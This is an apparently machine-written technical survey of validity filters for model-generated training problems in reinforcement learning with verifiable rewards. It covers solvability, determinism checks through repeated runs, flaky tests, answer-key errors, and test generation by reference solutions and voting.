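# Validity filters for model-generated training problems: solvability, determinism and answer uniqueness

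## What makes a generated training problem invalid?

A validity filter is a check that removes a faulty practice problem before a language model trains on it. Developers train language models in mathematics and programming largely on problems whose answers a computer can check. People wrote the early collections, but models outgrow any fixed collection. *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (Wolf, Watts and colleagues, 2026) argues that hand-written problems cannot keep pace, so developers now have language models write new ones. Many of these unfiltered problems are trivial, impossible or too badly stated to have a definite answer.

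### Learning from checked answers

The training method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model being trained, called the solver, receives a problem and writes several separate attempts at it. A checker, usually a short program, compares each final answer with a stored answer key or runs the submitted code against tests, then gives a reward of 1 or 0. The training algorithm then adjusts the solver to make attempts like the rewarded ones more likely.

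Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used algorithm of this kind, compares each attempt with the rest of a group of attempts at the same problem. Each attempt gets an advantage, a number that determines how strongly the update promotes or suppresses it. *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (He, Sun and colleagues, 2026) defines the advantage as the attempt's reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. In an example from *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026), four attempts with rewards 1, 0, 1, 0 have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so their advantages are 1, −1, 1, −1.

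If all four attempts earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the solver learns nothing from the problem, whether it always succeeded or always failed. In mathematics experiments with five model sizes, He and colleagues found this in 28–45% of training batches. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) derives the size of the training signal as √(k(G − k))/G when k of G attempts are rewarded. With eight attempts, the signal is 0.5 when four succeed and about 0.33 when only one does.

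If no attempt at a broken problem can earn a reward, GRPO wastes computing time but leaves the solver unchanged. A problem that rewards wrong attempts does more damage, because it trains the solver to produce more of them.

### The loop of generator and solver

The generator is the model that writes the problems; papers also call it the proposer, challenger or conjecturer. It may be a separate model or the solver itself in a second role. The best-known system in which the solver writes its own problems is *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), which uses no problems written by people. It starts from a single program that returns its input unchanged, and builds every later problem from a triple of a Python program, an input, and the program's output for that input. It makes three types of problem this way.

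- Predict the output. The generator writes a program and an input, and Python runs the program to obtain the answer key. The solver receives the program and the input and has to work out the result.
- Find an input. The solver receives the program and the output and has to supply an input that leads from one to the other. Several inputs may do so, and the checker therefore runs the program on whatever the solver submits and compares outputs, not inputs.
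- Write the program. The generator takes an existing program and adds a set of new inputs and a short message about what the program does. The solver receives the message and half of the input-output pairs, and its program must also handle the other half. Without the message the problem would be underdetermined, since infinitely many programs fit any finite set of pairs.

In each round, the generator receives a few earlier problems and an instruction to write something different. Python then runs the new program, and the system discards it if it crashes, returns nothing, uses a forbidden software package or gives different outputs on two runs. The solver attempts each remaining problem several times, and the problem's solve rate is the share of attempts that earn reward. The generator earns nothing if the solve rate is 0 or 1, and otherwise earns 1 minus the solve rate, so it earns 0.875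 for a problem solved in one of eight attempts. A single update then trains the model in both roles.

Every problem that passes the checks goes into a store, regardless of its reward. Later rounds draw on that store for the generator's examples and for spare training problems, so one faulty problem can come back many times. Zhao and colleagues also compare each reward with the average over all problems of the same type, rather than over attempts at the same problem as in GRPO. A problem that no attempt solves can therefore still change the solver.

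Other fields use the same loop but check answers differently. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026), a conjecturer writes simpler statements related to theorems that the solver has not yet proved, and the compiler for Lean, a language for formal proofs, checks each attempted proof. R-Zero, a system for ordinary mathematics questions, has no such checker and uses the solver's most frequent answer as the answer key.

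Validity is separate from difficulty. Wolf and colleagues treat validity as a yes-or-no check. A mathematics problem needs a clear statement, a program has to run, and a planted software bug has to make a previously passing test fail. They then assess usefulness, which depends on the solver. In mathematics and code, they count a problem as useful if one, two or three attempts out of eight succeed. A generator can therefore produce valid problems that have no value. For example, Absolute Zero's generator tends to drift back to programs that merely return their input, according to Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*.

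### The parts of a problem and their defects

A problem has up to four parts. The statement is what the solver receives, along with any files and software it needs. The answer key holds the expected answer; programming problems usually have tests instead. The reference solution is a program, patch or worked solution that the problem's maker believes is correct and uses to produce or check the key or tests. The checker applies the key or tests to a submission and sets the reward. A Lean theorem, for example, needs no answer key because the compiler checks the proof itself.

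*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026), a repaired set of programming problems from real software projects, defines a problem as valid if every solution that satisfies the statement passes and every other solution fails. A problem with no solution also meets this definition if every submission fails, so a training problem must also have at least one solution.

A problem may be impossible to solve as stated. "Find two odd whole numbers whose sum is 7" has no answer. When the solver works on a real computer system, a missing file can also make a problem unsolvable. In *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents*, Yao, Pang and colleagues (2026) audited synthetic problems for models that operate a command line and found one whose tests rely on a reference program that the setup never creates. A statement can also be ill-posed, meaning that it contradicts itself, omits necessary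 information or has more than one reading. "A triangle has sides of length 5 and 7; what is its area?" leaves out the angle between the sides. Yao and colleagues sensibly count a problem as ambiguous only if two equally reasonable readings lead to different outputs and the tests accept only one of them. Having several ways to reach a solution is not a defect.

The answer key can be wrong. One problem in the same audit required the value of (1 − e^−2.99) × 0.7 to six decimal places. The correct answer is 0.664799, but the stored one was 0.664815, so a correct attempt received no reward. When a model writes the key, its misreading of the problem can carry over into the key. *When Can Self-Play Fix a False Belief?* (2026) studies this risk by deliberately planting such misreadings. In other problems, the answer varies between runs. If a program shuffles a list and returns its first element,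 a solver can match the stored output only by luck. Absolute Zero's two-run check is designed to catch such nondeterministic programs.

Tests can be too lax or too strict. Dan and colleagues describe a problem about adding a cache, a store for recently used data, in which the tests covered only the error cases. A read function that always reported failure and a write function that did nothing would have passed. Yao and colleagues give an example of a test that was too strict. The problem statement required a web server to listen on 127.0.0.1:8080, and the solver configured exactly that, but the test rejected it because its search pattern matched only "listen 8080". Tests can also be too strict about formatting. In a manual audit of 20 problems, *ProbeAgent* (2026) found tests that required particular spacing or field order although the statement specified neither. Six of the 20 had either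 a wrong expected value or an ambiguity about format.

The last defect is a problem with several correct answers and a checker that rewards only one. If the problem is "find an integer whose square is 9" and the checker compares submissions with a stored 3, then −3 gets no reward. Changing the problem statement rather than the checker may fix this. *Questioning the Questions* (Li, Huang et al., 2026) counts a question with several solutions as valid if it explicitly asks for all of them and a checker can grade the complete set.

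Overly strict tests and single-answer checkers withhold reward from correct work, while lax tests reward incorrect work. A wrong answer key can do both, because it penalises the right answer and rewards any attempt that makes the same mistake.

It is not always clear whether the statement or the test is at fault. In one problem that Dan and colleagues reviewed, the statement told the solver to report a directory's name, which was "Sample.app", but the test expected "Sample". The test could be too strict, or the statement could be missing a rule. Their engineers added the rule to the statement, following a policy of never rewriting a test to fit the instructions. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) also repairs statements, on the grounds that tests in such problems reject valid solutions because the statements omit details.

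Auditors disagree about labels for the same reason. Yao and colleagues had two language models independently sort 120 problems into eight categories, one of them "clean". The models chose the same category for only 22.5% of the problems, but for 83.3% they agreed on whether the problem was clean or defective. The second model confirmed 94 of the first model's 105 defective verdicts but only 6 of its 15 clean ones, so a count of clean problems from a single model is probably too high.

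Even so, the reported defect rates are high. The first of those models flagged over 60% of the problems in the main pool that Yao and colleagues examined, most often for lax tests. It found only 10.1% of problems clean in a second pool and 3.3% in a third. Among 1,317 invalid mathematics questions from R-Zero, Li and colleagues report 28.9% with contradictions, 27.5% with no solution, 23.9% with ambiguities and 13.7% with missing information. That breakdown omits wrong answer keys because the labelling model judged the questions without them. Defects also occur in problems that came from human software projects, where Dan and colleagues repaired or discarded 480 of 731.

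### A filter as a classifier

A filter only has to decide whether a problem stays, and it can go wrong in two ways. A false accept is an invalid problem that the filter lets through. A false reject is a valid problem that it throws away. (Both concern problems; a checker's mistakes about individual answers are a different matter.) Let q be the share of generated problems that are invalid, a the fraction of invalid problems that pass, and r the fraction of valid problems that the filter rejects. Invalid problems that pass make up qa of everything generated, and valid problems that pass make up (1 − q)(1 − r). The invalid share after filtering is therefore

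qa / (qa + (1 − q)(1 − r)).

In this invented example, a filter accepts a quarter of invalid problems (a = 0.25) and rejects a tenth of valid ones (r = 0.10). Three generators of different quality each write 1,000 problems.

| Invalid before filtering | Invalid problems that pass | Valid problems that pass | Invalid share after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50 | 720 | 6.5% |
| 60% | 150 | 360 | 29.4% |
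| 80% | 200 | 180 | 52.6% |

All three rows use the same filter. A worse generator produces more invalid problems and fewer valid ones, so invalid problems make up a larger share of what passes. The ratio of invalid to valid problems after filtering equals the ratio before, q/(1 − q), times a/(1 − r). The filter controls only a/(1 − r). To bring the 60% generator down to the 6.5% of the top row, the false-accept rate would have to fall from 25% to about 4%.

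Generators can produce more invalid questions as training continues. Li and colleagues sampled 200 questions from each of five rounds of R-Zero and had a stronger model judge them. The invalid share rose from 23.5% in the first round to 60.5% in the fifth. R-Zero keeps only questions on which between 30% and 80% of the solver's answers agree, but among those it kept in the fifth round, the invalid share was even higher, at 72.4%. The two fifth-round shares imply that an invalid question was about 1.7 times as likely to pass the filter as a valid one. The likely reason is that the filter selects for disagreement among the solver's answers, which ambiguous or contradictory questions produce much as hard questions do.

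A filter helps only if its false-accept rate, a, is smaller than 1 − r, where r is its false-reject rate. Li and colleagues trained a solver to recognise invalid questions, and its results on 297 held-out questions imply a false-accept rate of about 13.6% and a false-reject rate of about 40.5%, which comfortably meets that condition. If those rates carried over to R-Zero's questions, roughly 7% of the questions left after filtering would be invalid in the first round and 26% in the fifth. The filter would also discard about two in every five valid questions.

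The other way to get a cleaner set is to lower q itself. *Explorer-Zero* (2026) gives the generator no reward for a problem that fails its validity check. Li and colleagues feed their solver's verdicts into the generator's reward, and their system also penalises repetition. The valid share of the generator's questions rose from 88.0% in the first round to between 94.5% and 97.5% in rounds four to ten.

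Lowering q in this way can raise a, because the false-accept rate is an average over every kind of defect and a filter rarely catches all kinds equally well. Running a program twice will expose many programs that shuffle a list, but it cannot expose a test that is too lax. If the generator produces fewer shuffled lists and more lax tests, the false-accept rate rises even though the filter is unchanged. Rewarding the generator for passing the filter encourages this shift.

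## Does repeated execution show that an answer is fixed?

The simplest test for a nondeterministic problem is repeated execution, which means running the program again and checking whether the answer changes. This works well for programs whose output varies widely from run to run. It usually misses rare variation and variation that depends on something the runs share, such as the date or the machine.

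### Absolute Zero's three checks

Zhao and colleagues' Absolute Zero system checks each program in a fixed order. It saves the output of the first successful run as the provisional answer key, then rejects the program if it uses any of 15 forbidden Python modules and functions. If the program passes, the system compares the key with the output of a second run.

Zhao and colleagues present the list of forbidden names as a safety measure to stop generated code from damaging the system that runs it. But the list includes the modules for random numbers, dates, clocks and threads (parts of a program that run at the same time), so it also removes the most common sources of changing answers before the second run. It also excludes some valid problems. For example, it forbids `hashlib`, which always computes the same code from the same text.

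Zhao and colleagues define a deterministic program much more strictly than they test for one. Under their definition, the program's output for every possible input must stay the same over infinitely many independent runs. Their test runs the program only twice on one input, a limit they chose to save computing time.

Testing a program on one input is enough when the solver has to predict the output for that input. When the solver has to find an input, however, the checker runs the program once on an input that the filter may never have tried. For example, a program might return the word in a one-word list, but put the words of a longer list into a set, Python's unordered collection, and return whichever comes out first. The generator proposes a list containing only "red", and both of the filter's runs return "red". The solver then submits "red, blue". Python may store those two words in either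 order, so the same submission can earn a reward one time and nothing the next. Accepting any input that gives the right output is sensible, but it relies on the program being deterministic for inputs the filter has not tested.

The same gap may exist in the problems where the solver has to write a program, because these pair an already accepted program with new inputs. Zhao and colleagues write that every new input goes through the full procedure, but their pseudocode lists only a syntax check at that step.

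### How often a varying program passes

Suppose a program returns output i with probability p_i, and that its runs are independent. The probability that all of j runs return output i is p_i^j. The runs agree if they all return the first output, or all return the second, and so on, so the probability of agreement is

p_1^j + p_2^j + p_3^j + … = Σ p_i^j.

A filter that compares repeated runs wrongly accepts a nondeterministic program when the outputs happen to match. A program that flips a fair coin passes two runs with probability 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5, and one that picks uniformly from ten values passes with probability 10 × 0.1² = 0.1. A program that gives its usual output 99% of the time and a different one 1% of the time passes with probability 0.99² + 0.01² = 0.9802. More runs greatly reduce the probability of a false accept in the first two cases, but reduce it very little in the third.

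| Program | 2 runs | 3 runs | 10 runs | 100 runs | 299 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin flip | 50% | 25% | 0.2% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| One of ten values | 10% | 1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| Deviates in 1% of runs | 98.0% | 97.0% | 90.4% | 36.6% | 5.0% |
| Deviates in 0.1% of runs | 99.8% | 99.7% | 99.0% | 90.5% | 74.1% |

A 95% chance of seeing the 1% deviation at least once requires 299 runs. The probability of never seeing it in n runs is 0.99^n, which is at most 0.05 when n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1. The required number of runs is approximately 3 divided by the deviation rate, so a deviation of one in a thousand needs about 3,000 runs.

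Such rare deviations matter little if the solver only has to match a stored output. When two runs of the 1% program agree, the chance that both gave the unusual output is about one in 10,000, so the stored output is almost always the usual one. A coin-flip program that passes the check is worse, because the solver will match the stored output only half the time, however well it understands the program. Absolute Zero's generator would still earn a reward of about 0.5 for this problem, the same as for a sound problem that the solver gets right half the time.

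### Runs that share an environment

The formula assumes independent runs, but the code that Zhao and colleagues published calls the program twice in succession within a single Python process.

Python's built-in function `hash` turns a string into a number using a random seed chosen when Python starts. According to the documentation quoted in the Python bug tracker (2017), these numbers stay constant within a process but are unpredictable from one process to the next. Take a program that returns `hash(s) % 10`, the last digit of that number when it is positive. Across processes, the result is spread roughly evenly over ten values, so by the formula only 10% of such programs should pass two runs. But they all pass, because both calls run in the same process and use the same seed. The next time Python starts, the answer will probably be different. If the solver's task is to find an input, even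 the generator's own input will then usually fail.

The order of strings in a set depends on the same seed. A program that uses a set to remove duplicate words and returns the rest as a list therefore also passes, but may return a different order the next day. Sets of whole numbers do not have this problem, because Python randomises the hashes of strings and bytes but not of numbers.

Running the repeated calls in one process can also cause false rejects. Suppose a program keeps a counter outside its main function and adds 1 to it at every call. The second call gives a different result from the first, so the check discards the program, even though it would return the same answer each time in a new Python process.

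Let e be the environment, meaning everything the runs share, and let p_i(e) be the probability of output i in that environment. If j runs are otherwise independent, they all agree with probability Σ p_i(e)^j, and the overall false-accept rate is the average of this sum over environments. For two or more runs, the average of a power is never smaller than the power of the average, so runs in one environment agree at least as often as runs in separately chosen environments would. If the environment completely determines the output, repeating the run there adds no information.

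Software engineers have studied this problem for years as flaky tests, which pass on some runs and fail on others with no change to the code. A widely used classification lists ten causes: waiting for slow operations, concurrency, test order, resource leaks, network communication, time, reading and writing files, randomness, floating-point arithmetic and unordered collections. Most of these depend on conditions that two runs in quick succession are likely to share.

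One flaky test in the cvbase project starts a timer, sleeps for one second and checks that the measured time is within 10 milliseconds of one second. Leal, Silva and Teixeira (2026), in *Evaluating Shaker for Flaky Test Detection in Python Projects*, ran it 100 times on an idle machine, and it passed every time. When other work competed for the processor, it failed 6 times out of 100. They also ran 137 Python tests that earlier researchers had confirmed as flaky. On the new hardware, only 45.3% showed any variation, and 61 of the other 75 passed every time in up to 100 runs. A filter based on those runs would have accepted all 61 as stable.

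Verdicts on submitted programs show a similar pattern. *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations* (Ding, Tong and colleagues, 2026) repeated 1,929 archived tests of patches written by coding agents, running each three times with four processors and three times with a quarter of one. Only two gave varying verdicts under normal conditions, but 23 contradicted the archived verdict in all six runs. Nine of the 23 involved tests that fetch an outside web address, which the isolated machines could not reach. Seven resulted from a change to the list of required tests. The other seven have no known cause, and their disagreement with the archive disappeared on a second computer. Rebuilding the packaged operating systems and libraries changed the majority verdict in 16 cases. Changes in the testing setup thus affected many more verdicts than chance variation between runs.

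### Varying the environment or fixing it

One remedy is to vary the conditions between runs. A filter can start each run in a new process with a new hash seed, change the date and time zone, shuffle the order of tests and use another machine. If the runs sample the relevant conditions independently, the agreement formula applies again. For `hash(s) % 10`, starting a new Python process for the second run would reduce the false-accept rate from 100% to about 10%.

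However, varying the run conditions helps only if it affects the cause of the flakiness. Leal and colleagues tested Shaker, a tool that puts heavy load on the processor and memory while tests run. Its developers had reported that it found 95% of the flaky tests in a set of Android applications, compared with 37.5% for plain repetition. On the Python tests, with 100 runs each, Shaker found 37.2% and plain repetition found 35.8%, which is not a meaningful difference. Most of the flaky Python tests varied because of randomness or the network, which a busy processor doesn't affect. The load also kept some tests from installing or finishing.

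The opposite remedy is to hold the environment constant. Developers can fix the hash seed and the seeds of random number generators, freeze library versions and replay recorded network responses. This suits problems in which the solver can run code in the same environment, but it suits prediction problems less well. For example, fixing the hash seed gives `hash(s) % 10` a stable answer, but a solver that receives only the program and the string cannot work it out by reasoning, because the problem statement lacks the information that determines it.

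For prediction problems, restricting the language is the better option. Absolute Zero partly does this with its list of forbidden modules. A stricter filter could also forbid `hash` and require programs to sort a set before turning it into a list. Each new restriction excludes some harmless programs. This is usually acceptable because generating replacements takes little compute, unless the restriction removes a whole kind of reasoning from the training problems.

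### Comparing values instead of text

Repeated runs can also produce different output when the answer has not changed. A program that returns a set of two words may display it as `{'red', 'blue'}` in one process and `{'blue', 'red'}` in another. The two sets are equal, but a filter that compares the displayed text rejects the program. Varying the hash seed more produces more of these false rejections. Differences between library versions also cause them. For example, NumPy 2 displays `np.float64(0.3)` where earlier versions displayed `0.3`.

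Absolute Zero avoids most of these errors by comparing values in Python. Its checker likewise accepts a set in any order and a fraction in any equivalent form. One exception is NaN, the value for an undefined numerical result. Python treats NaN as unequal to itself, so the two-run check discards every program that returns it.

Decimal arithmetic is harder to handle because computers round the result of each addition. In Python, 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001 when added from left to right, but 0.6 when the last two numbers are added first. If several threads contribute to a total, the order of addition may change from run to run. When the total itself is the answer, a small tolerance, such as one part in a billion, prevents a false reject. But if the program then checks whether the total equals exactly 0.6, it really is nondeterministic, because the answer can switch between true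 and false, and a tolerance no longer helps.

### Reruns for software repositories

Problems built from real software projects need tests that always give the same verdict on the same solution. Banning a few modules is not a practical way to ensure this, because the tests use files, clocks, network connections and third-party libraries. Tests written by models need particular care. *Beyond Test Presence* (2026) identifies careless file handling and nondeterministic functions as a major cause of flakiness in these tests.

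The usual filter runs the reference solution several times. Deng, Da and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-Bench Pro*, ran each problem's tests "several times" and kept the problem only if they passed consistently. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Rollout Replay*, ran the reference patch three times in separate environments, with different random seeds and shuffled test orders, and kept a problem only if every run gave identical results. Their filter removed 166 of the 2,438 problems (6.8%) in SWE-Gym and 9.4% of those in SWE-rebench, both collections of problems from real projects.

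Most of the 166 discarded SWE-Gym problems had tests that depended on set order, hash randomisation or hidden time-zone conversion. The tests also need to be shuffled, because repeating them in a fixed order cannot expose dependence on that order. If one test creates a file that another needs, the second passes every time the suite runs in its original order. Leal and colleagues cite a large study of Python projects in which such dependence accounted for 59% of flaky tests.

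Li, Wang and colleagues also freeze parts of the environment. They install libraries from a private copy of the package index, so every installation gets the same versions. For the few problems whose tests contact outside services, the system records each request and reply while the reference patch runs, then returns the recorded reply whenever a later request matches. They exclude the problem if a request has no match. Some variation remains because some tests depend on the order in which the file system lists files.

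Freezing the environment around the reference solution can produce wrong verdicts. Ding and colleagues rebuilt a store of software libraries with only the versions the reference patch needed, and tried it on 11 problems chosen because their reference patches change library versions. The reference patch passed on all 11. Of 15 other patches that the original tests had accepted, 6 failed, and all 6 passed once they had access to the libraries they required. Because the problems were chosen this way, the result does not show how common such failures are, but it does show that a perfectly repeatable test can reject working solutions for reasons unrelated to the task.

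Three runs are likely to catch only frequent variation. In *A Large-Scale Dynamic Characterization of Flaky Tests in Quantum Software*, Kim, Khoramrokh and colleagues (2025) ran the test suite of Qiskit, a library for quantum computing, 10,000 times for each of 23 releases, using about 70 years of processor time. Among 27,026 distinct tests they found 62 flaky ones, with a median failure rate of 9 in 10,000. At that rate, three runs have about a 0.3% chance of showing a failure, and it takes roughly 3,300 runs to have a 95% chance. These counts are lower bounds, because the researchers kept the test order and environment fixed. One release showed no flaky tests, while the releases immediately before and after it showed 21 and 18.

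An earlier study of ordinary software, which Kim and colleagues cite, also found that a small number of runs can miss most flaky tests. It identified 811 flaky tests with 10,000 runs per project. Ten runs would have found about 26% of them, 100 runs 45% and 1,000 runs 67%.

The flaky tests that are hardest to find do the least harm individually. Suppose a test fails a correct solution with probability p on each independent run. It passes a filter of j runs with probability (1 − p)^j, and a share p of correct solutions then go unrewarded. The expected loss is therefore p(1 − p)^j, which is largest when p = 1/(j + 1). With three runs, the worst case is a test that fails a quarter of the time. 42% of such tests pass the filter, for an expected loss of about 10.5%. With ten runs, the worst-case loss falls to about 3.5%. Going from three runs to ten is therefore worthwhile where computing time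 permits, but thousands of runs per problem would add very little.

Small failure rates add up when a problem has many tests. If 100 tests each fail independently in 9 of 10,000 runs, a correct solution fails the suite about 8.6% of the time. The calculation covers only failures that occur independently on each run. If a test stops working after a certain date, every correct solution fails from then on, even though the test passed every time the filter ran it.

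The rule for combining runs matters as much as their number. Ding and colleagues mention a training pipeline that retries a failed reference run up to ten times. Retrying makes sense after a temporary machine fault. But if one pass is enough to admit a problem, a problem whose test fails half the time has a more than 99.9% chance of being admitted within ten attempts. If all ten runs had to pass, the chance would be about 0.1%.

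### Answers that are stable and wrong

Repeated runs cannot detect an answer that is wrong but the same every time. This hardly matters for Absolute Zero's prediction problems, because the program is the problem statement and its output is correct by definition. It matters more when the statement describes the task in words. In the program-writing problems, Zhao and colleagues place no constraints on the generator's message about the original program. If the message asks for the largest number in a list but the program returns the last one, every run on the same list gives the same output, which is wrong whenever the last number is not the largest.

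The same applies to a mathematics key produced by a faulty program, and to a test that requires something missing from the problem statement. The public problems in SWE-Bench Pro had all passed repeated runs of their reference solutions. But according to Ding and colleagues, OpenAI estimated in July 2026 that about 30% of them were broken, including some whose tests reject working solutions.

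## What does checking tests against a reference solution establish?

If a reference solution passes a problem's tests, at least one program can pass them, and the software that runs them works. The check therefore removes problems on which no submission could succeed. It doesn't show that the tests reject wrong programs, accept correct programs that work differently from the reference, or use only inputs that the problem statement allows.

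### How a generated problem gets its tests

A test for a contest-style programming problem pairs an input with an expected output. A model can write the inputs itself, but these often miss boundary cases or break the limits set in the problem statement, according to *Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026). Many pipelines therefore have the model write a program that generates the inputs.

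*CodeContests-O* (Cai, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses this method. GPT-5 first lists the limits in the problem statement and the mistakes programmers are likely to make. It then writes a program that generates test inputs, with adjustable settings such as data size, and commands that run the program with different settings. The reference solution runs on each input, and its output becomes the expected output.

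Some pipelines add a validator, a separate program that checks each input against the limits in the problem statement. If the statement specifies a list of 1 to 100 different numbers, the validator should reject an empty list and a list that repeats a number.

Wu, Li and colleagues (*Coder*, 2026) compared the two ways of making test inputs on contest problems with known solutions. The solutions passed 77.4% of the tests when the model wrote the inputs directly, and 87.9% when it wrote programs to generate them using a library designed for contest data.

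How much it means for the reference solution to pass a test depends on where the expected output came from. If the reference produced it, the reference passes automatically, because its output is compared with its own earlier output. If a model worked out the expected output from the problem statement alone, agreement is evidence that both the output and the reference are correct. Zhang and colleagues have a model propose an output along with each input, but their pipeline then overwrites it with the reference's output. A disagreement therefore never counts against the problem, even though it could mean the reference is wrong.

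### Voting when there is no trusted solution

A newly generated problem usually has no verified solution. Wu and colleagues faced this when they trained X-Coder, a series of coding models, on problems, solutions and tests written by other models. Their dual verification procedure produces the tests' expected outputs and a reference solution together.

1. Models write several candidate solutions and a set of test inputs.
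2. Every candidate runs on every input. The most common output for an input becomes its expected output.
3. Each test gets a weight from 1 to 4 according to the size of its input file, on the assumption that larger inputs are harder.
4. The pipeline randomly splits the tests into two halves.
5. The candidate with the highest weighted score on the first half becomes the provisional reference solution.
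6. If the same candidate also has the highest unweighted score on the second half, the pipeline keeps it, along with the first half of the tests. Otherwise it discards the problem.

The second half guards against a candidate that did well on the first half by luck. It doesn't guard against a mistake that most candidates share, because the same candidates voted on the outputs in both halves. The vote also doesn't require a minimum share of the votes to win, so with eight candidates, an output that three of them produce wins if no other output appears more than twice.

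Wu and colleagues measured the errors on 500 problems from TACO-verified, a collection of contest problems with checked tests. They kept 20 tests per problem, had the model DeepSeek-R1 write the candidate solutions, and compared the voted outputs with the true ones. The share of voted outputs that were wrong was 5.61% with four voters, 5.27% with eight and 4.87% with sixteen, so quadrupling the number of voters removed only about an eighth of the errors. Most of the remaining errors must be cases where the model gives the same wrong output more often than the right one, and more votes from the same model will not correct those.

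Mixing models helps more. In another test on 500 TACO-verified problems, four R1 solutions produced 89.9% correct outputs, while two from R1 and two from Qwen3 produced 92.6%. Eight mixed solutions produced 92.9%. The R1-only figure is 4.5 percentage points lower than in the first test, although the set-up appears to be the same. The paper does not explain the gap, so the 5.27% is best treated as a rough estimate.

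An error rate per test also understates the share of problems affected. If wrong outputs fell independently on 5.27% of tests, only about 34% of problems would have correct outputs for all 20 tests (0.9473²⁰ ≈ 0.34). But the errors probably cluster in certain problems, since the selected reference solution passed all 20 true tests in 85% of cases. Wu and colleagues report a 7.85% error rate for these selected solutions, which is the share of tests they failed. 15% of the solutions failed at least one test.

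People wrote the TACO problems, and generated ones are likely to be less clear. When Wu and colleagues manually reviewed 150 generated problems, they judged 90.0% well defined and found correct voted outputs in 87.3%. Of the incorrect outputs, 94% were empty because the problem statement required a function without specifying what a complete program should read or print. Any program that prints nothing would pass a test with an empty expected output. A simple rule now removes these tests, which had passed the vote.

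### Tests that accept wrong programs

The most direct way to find lax tests is to run them on programs known to be wrong. Contest websites store many such programs, because they keep users' submissions with a verdict on each. Cai and colleagues' cleaned collection has an average of 594 wrong and 309 correct submissions per problem. A wrong submission that passes every test reveals a gap in the tests, and a correct one that fails suggests a faulty test. GPT-5 receives these cases and revises the program that generates the inputs, along with its commands. It repeats this for up to three rounds, or until the tests accept at least 95% of the correct submissions and reject at least 90% of the wrong ones.

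They compared the result with the original CodeContests tests and with two other sets of machine-made tests, CodeContests+ and HardTests.

| Tests | Correct submissions accepted | Wrong submissions rejected |
|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | 85.2% | 81.5% |
| CodeContests+, smallest set | 85.7% | 86.0% |
| CodeContests+, largest set | 83.8% | 89.4% |
| HardTests | 68.1% | 89.2% |
| CodeContests-O, before feedback | 86.0% | 89.4% |
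| CodeContests-O, after three rounds | 89.4% | 90.9% |

The original tests accepted 18.5% of the wrong submissions, and the revised ones accepted 9.1% with fewer than half as many tests per problem. Most of that improvement came before any feedback. The three rounds of revision added only 1.5 percentage points to the share of wrong submissions rejected and 3.3 points to the share of correct ones accepted. Cai and colleagues calculated these rates on a pool that includes the submissions used to guide the revisions, so the tests might be somewhat less accurate on new submissions.

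A newly generated problem has no such archive, so a model has to write the wrong programs too. Zhang and colleagues ask a model for programs with subtle mistakes, such as a missing boundary case. They keep programs that pass some but not all of the existing tests, and only one for each pattern of passes and failures. The model then writes new tests that the reference should pass and at least one faulty program should fail. For a problem about the lengths of a tree's edges, this produced 12 faulty programs and 75 new tests. The pipeline then groups the tests by which faulty programs they catch and picks about 40 from across the groups.

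A faulty program that passes all the existing tests never enters the pool, because the pipeline cannot distinguish it from a correct one. Every program in the pool therefore contains a mistake that the existing tests already catch. The new tests may also catch other mistakes, but running them on the pool cannot establish whether they do.

### Tests that reject correct programs

HardTests takes its expected outputs from a reference solution, so that solution passes by construction. Yet its tests rejected 32% of the submissions that contest websites had marked correct. Cai and colleagues suggest that HardTests' focus on extreme cases may be the cause.

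Adding tests can cause more correct programs to be rejected. The largest version of CodeContests+, with about 97 tests per problem, rejects more wrong submissions than the smallest, with about 25, but it also rejects more correct ones. A program must pass every test to be accepted, so an extra test can only add rejections. Some correct programs are rejected because a problem has several correct outputs, and Cai and colleagues found that a checker that allows for this raised the acceptance rate for every set of tests.

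A submission marked correct can fail a new test for reasons other than a faulty test. Chambon, Zheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* that the submission may be mislabeled, or the problem may be unsuitable for automatic testing. They first reran human submissions on the original tests to confirm the submissions' labels. For each problem, a model then wrote ten programs to generate inputs, and the pipeline took 15 inputs from each program. It kept an input only if the human solutions agreed on the output.

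Further filters removed tests that caused many crashes or timeouts, and relabelled submissions that the new tests contradicted. They also dropped problems that had few correct solutions or too many wrong submissions that had passed. Of 12,275 problems, 2,723 (22%) remained. Chambon and colleagues accepted this loss to get cleaner labels. Many of the 9,552 discarded problems were probably valid, since a problem may have few correct submissions because it is difficult. A team that can easily produce new problems can accept such losses, but the filter will also bias the collection towards problems that many people solved.

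### Inputs that break the problem's own rules

A reference solution may run without failing on an input that the problem statement forbids. Zhang and colleagues examined about 3,300 problems with roughly 200 raw tests each. Their validators rejected about 30% of these tests as invalid, but the reference solutions had run on all the rejected tests, so that check would have removed none of them.

Manual inspection showed that about 10% of the tests the validators accepted were still invalid. Out of every 100 raw tests, the validators rejected about 30 and accepted about 7 invalid ones. If all the rejections were right, they missed about 19% of the invalid tests (7 of 37).

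In the tree problem, the solver receives the shape of a tree and, for each point, the sum of its distances to all the others. It has to recover the length of every edge, and the problem statement guarantees that all the lengths are whole numbers of at least 1. The validator checked that the points formed a tree and that the sums were within the allowed range, but not whether any whole-number lengths could produce those sums.

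One accepted input has eight points in a row, with total distances to the other points of 32 for the first and 28 for the second. Moving from the first point to the second brings seven points closer by the length of the edge between them and takes one point further away by the same amount, so the total falls by six times that length. Since it falls by 4, the length must be two thirds. The reference outputs 0 for this edge, which is consistent with dividing 4 by 6 and rounding down. A correct program that rounds differently, or that stops when it finds an impossible input, would fail the test.

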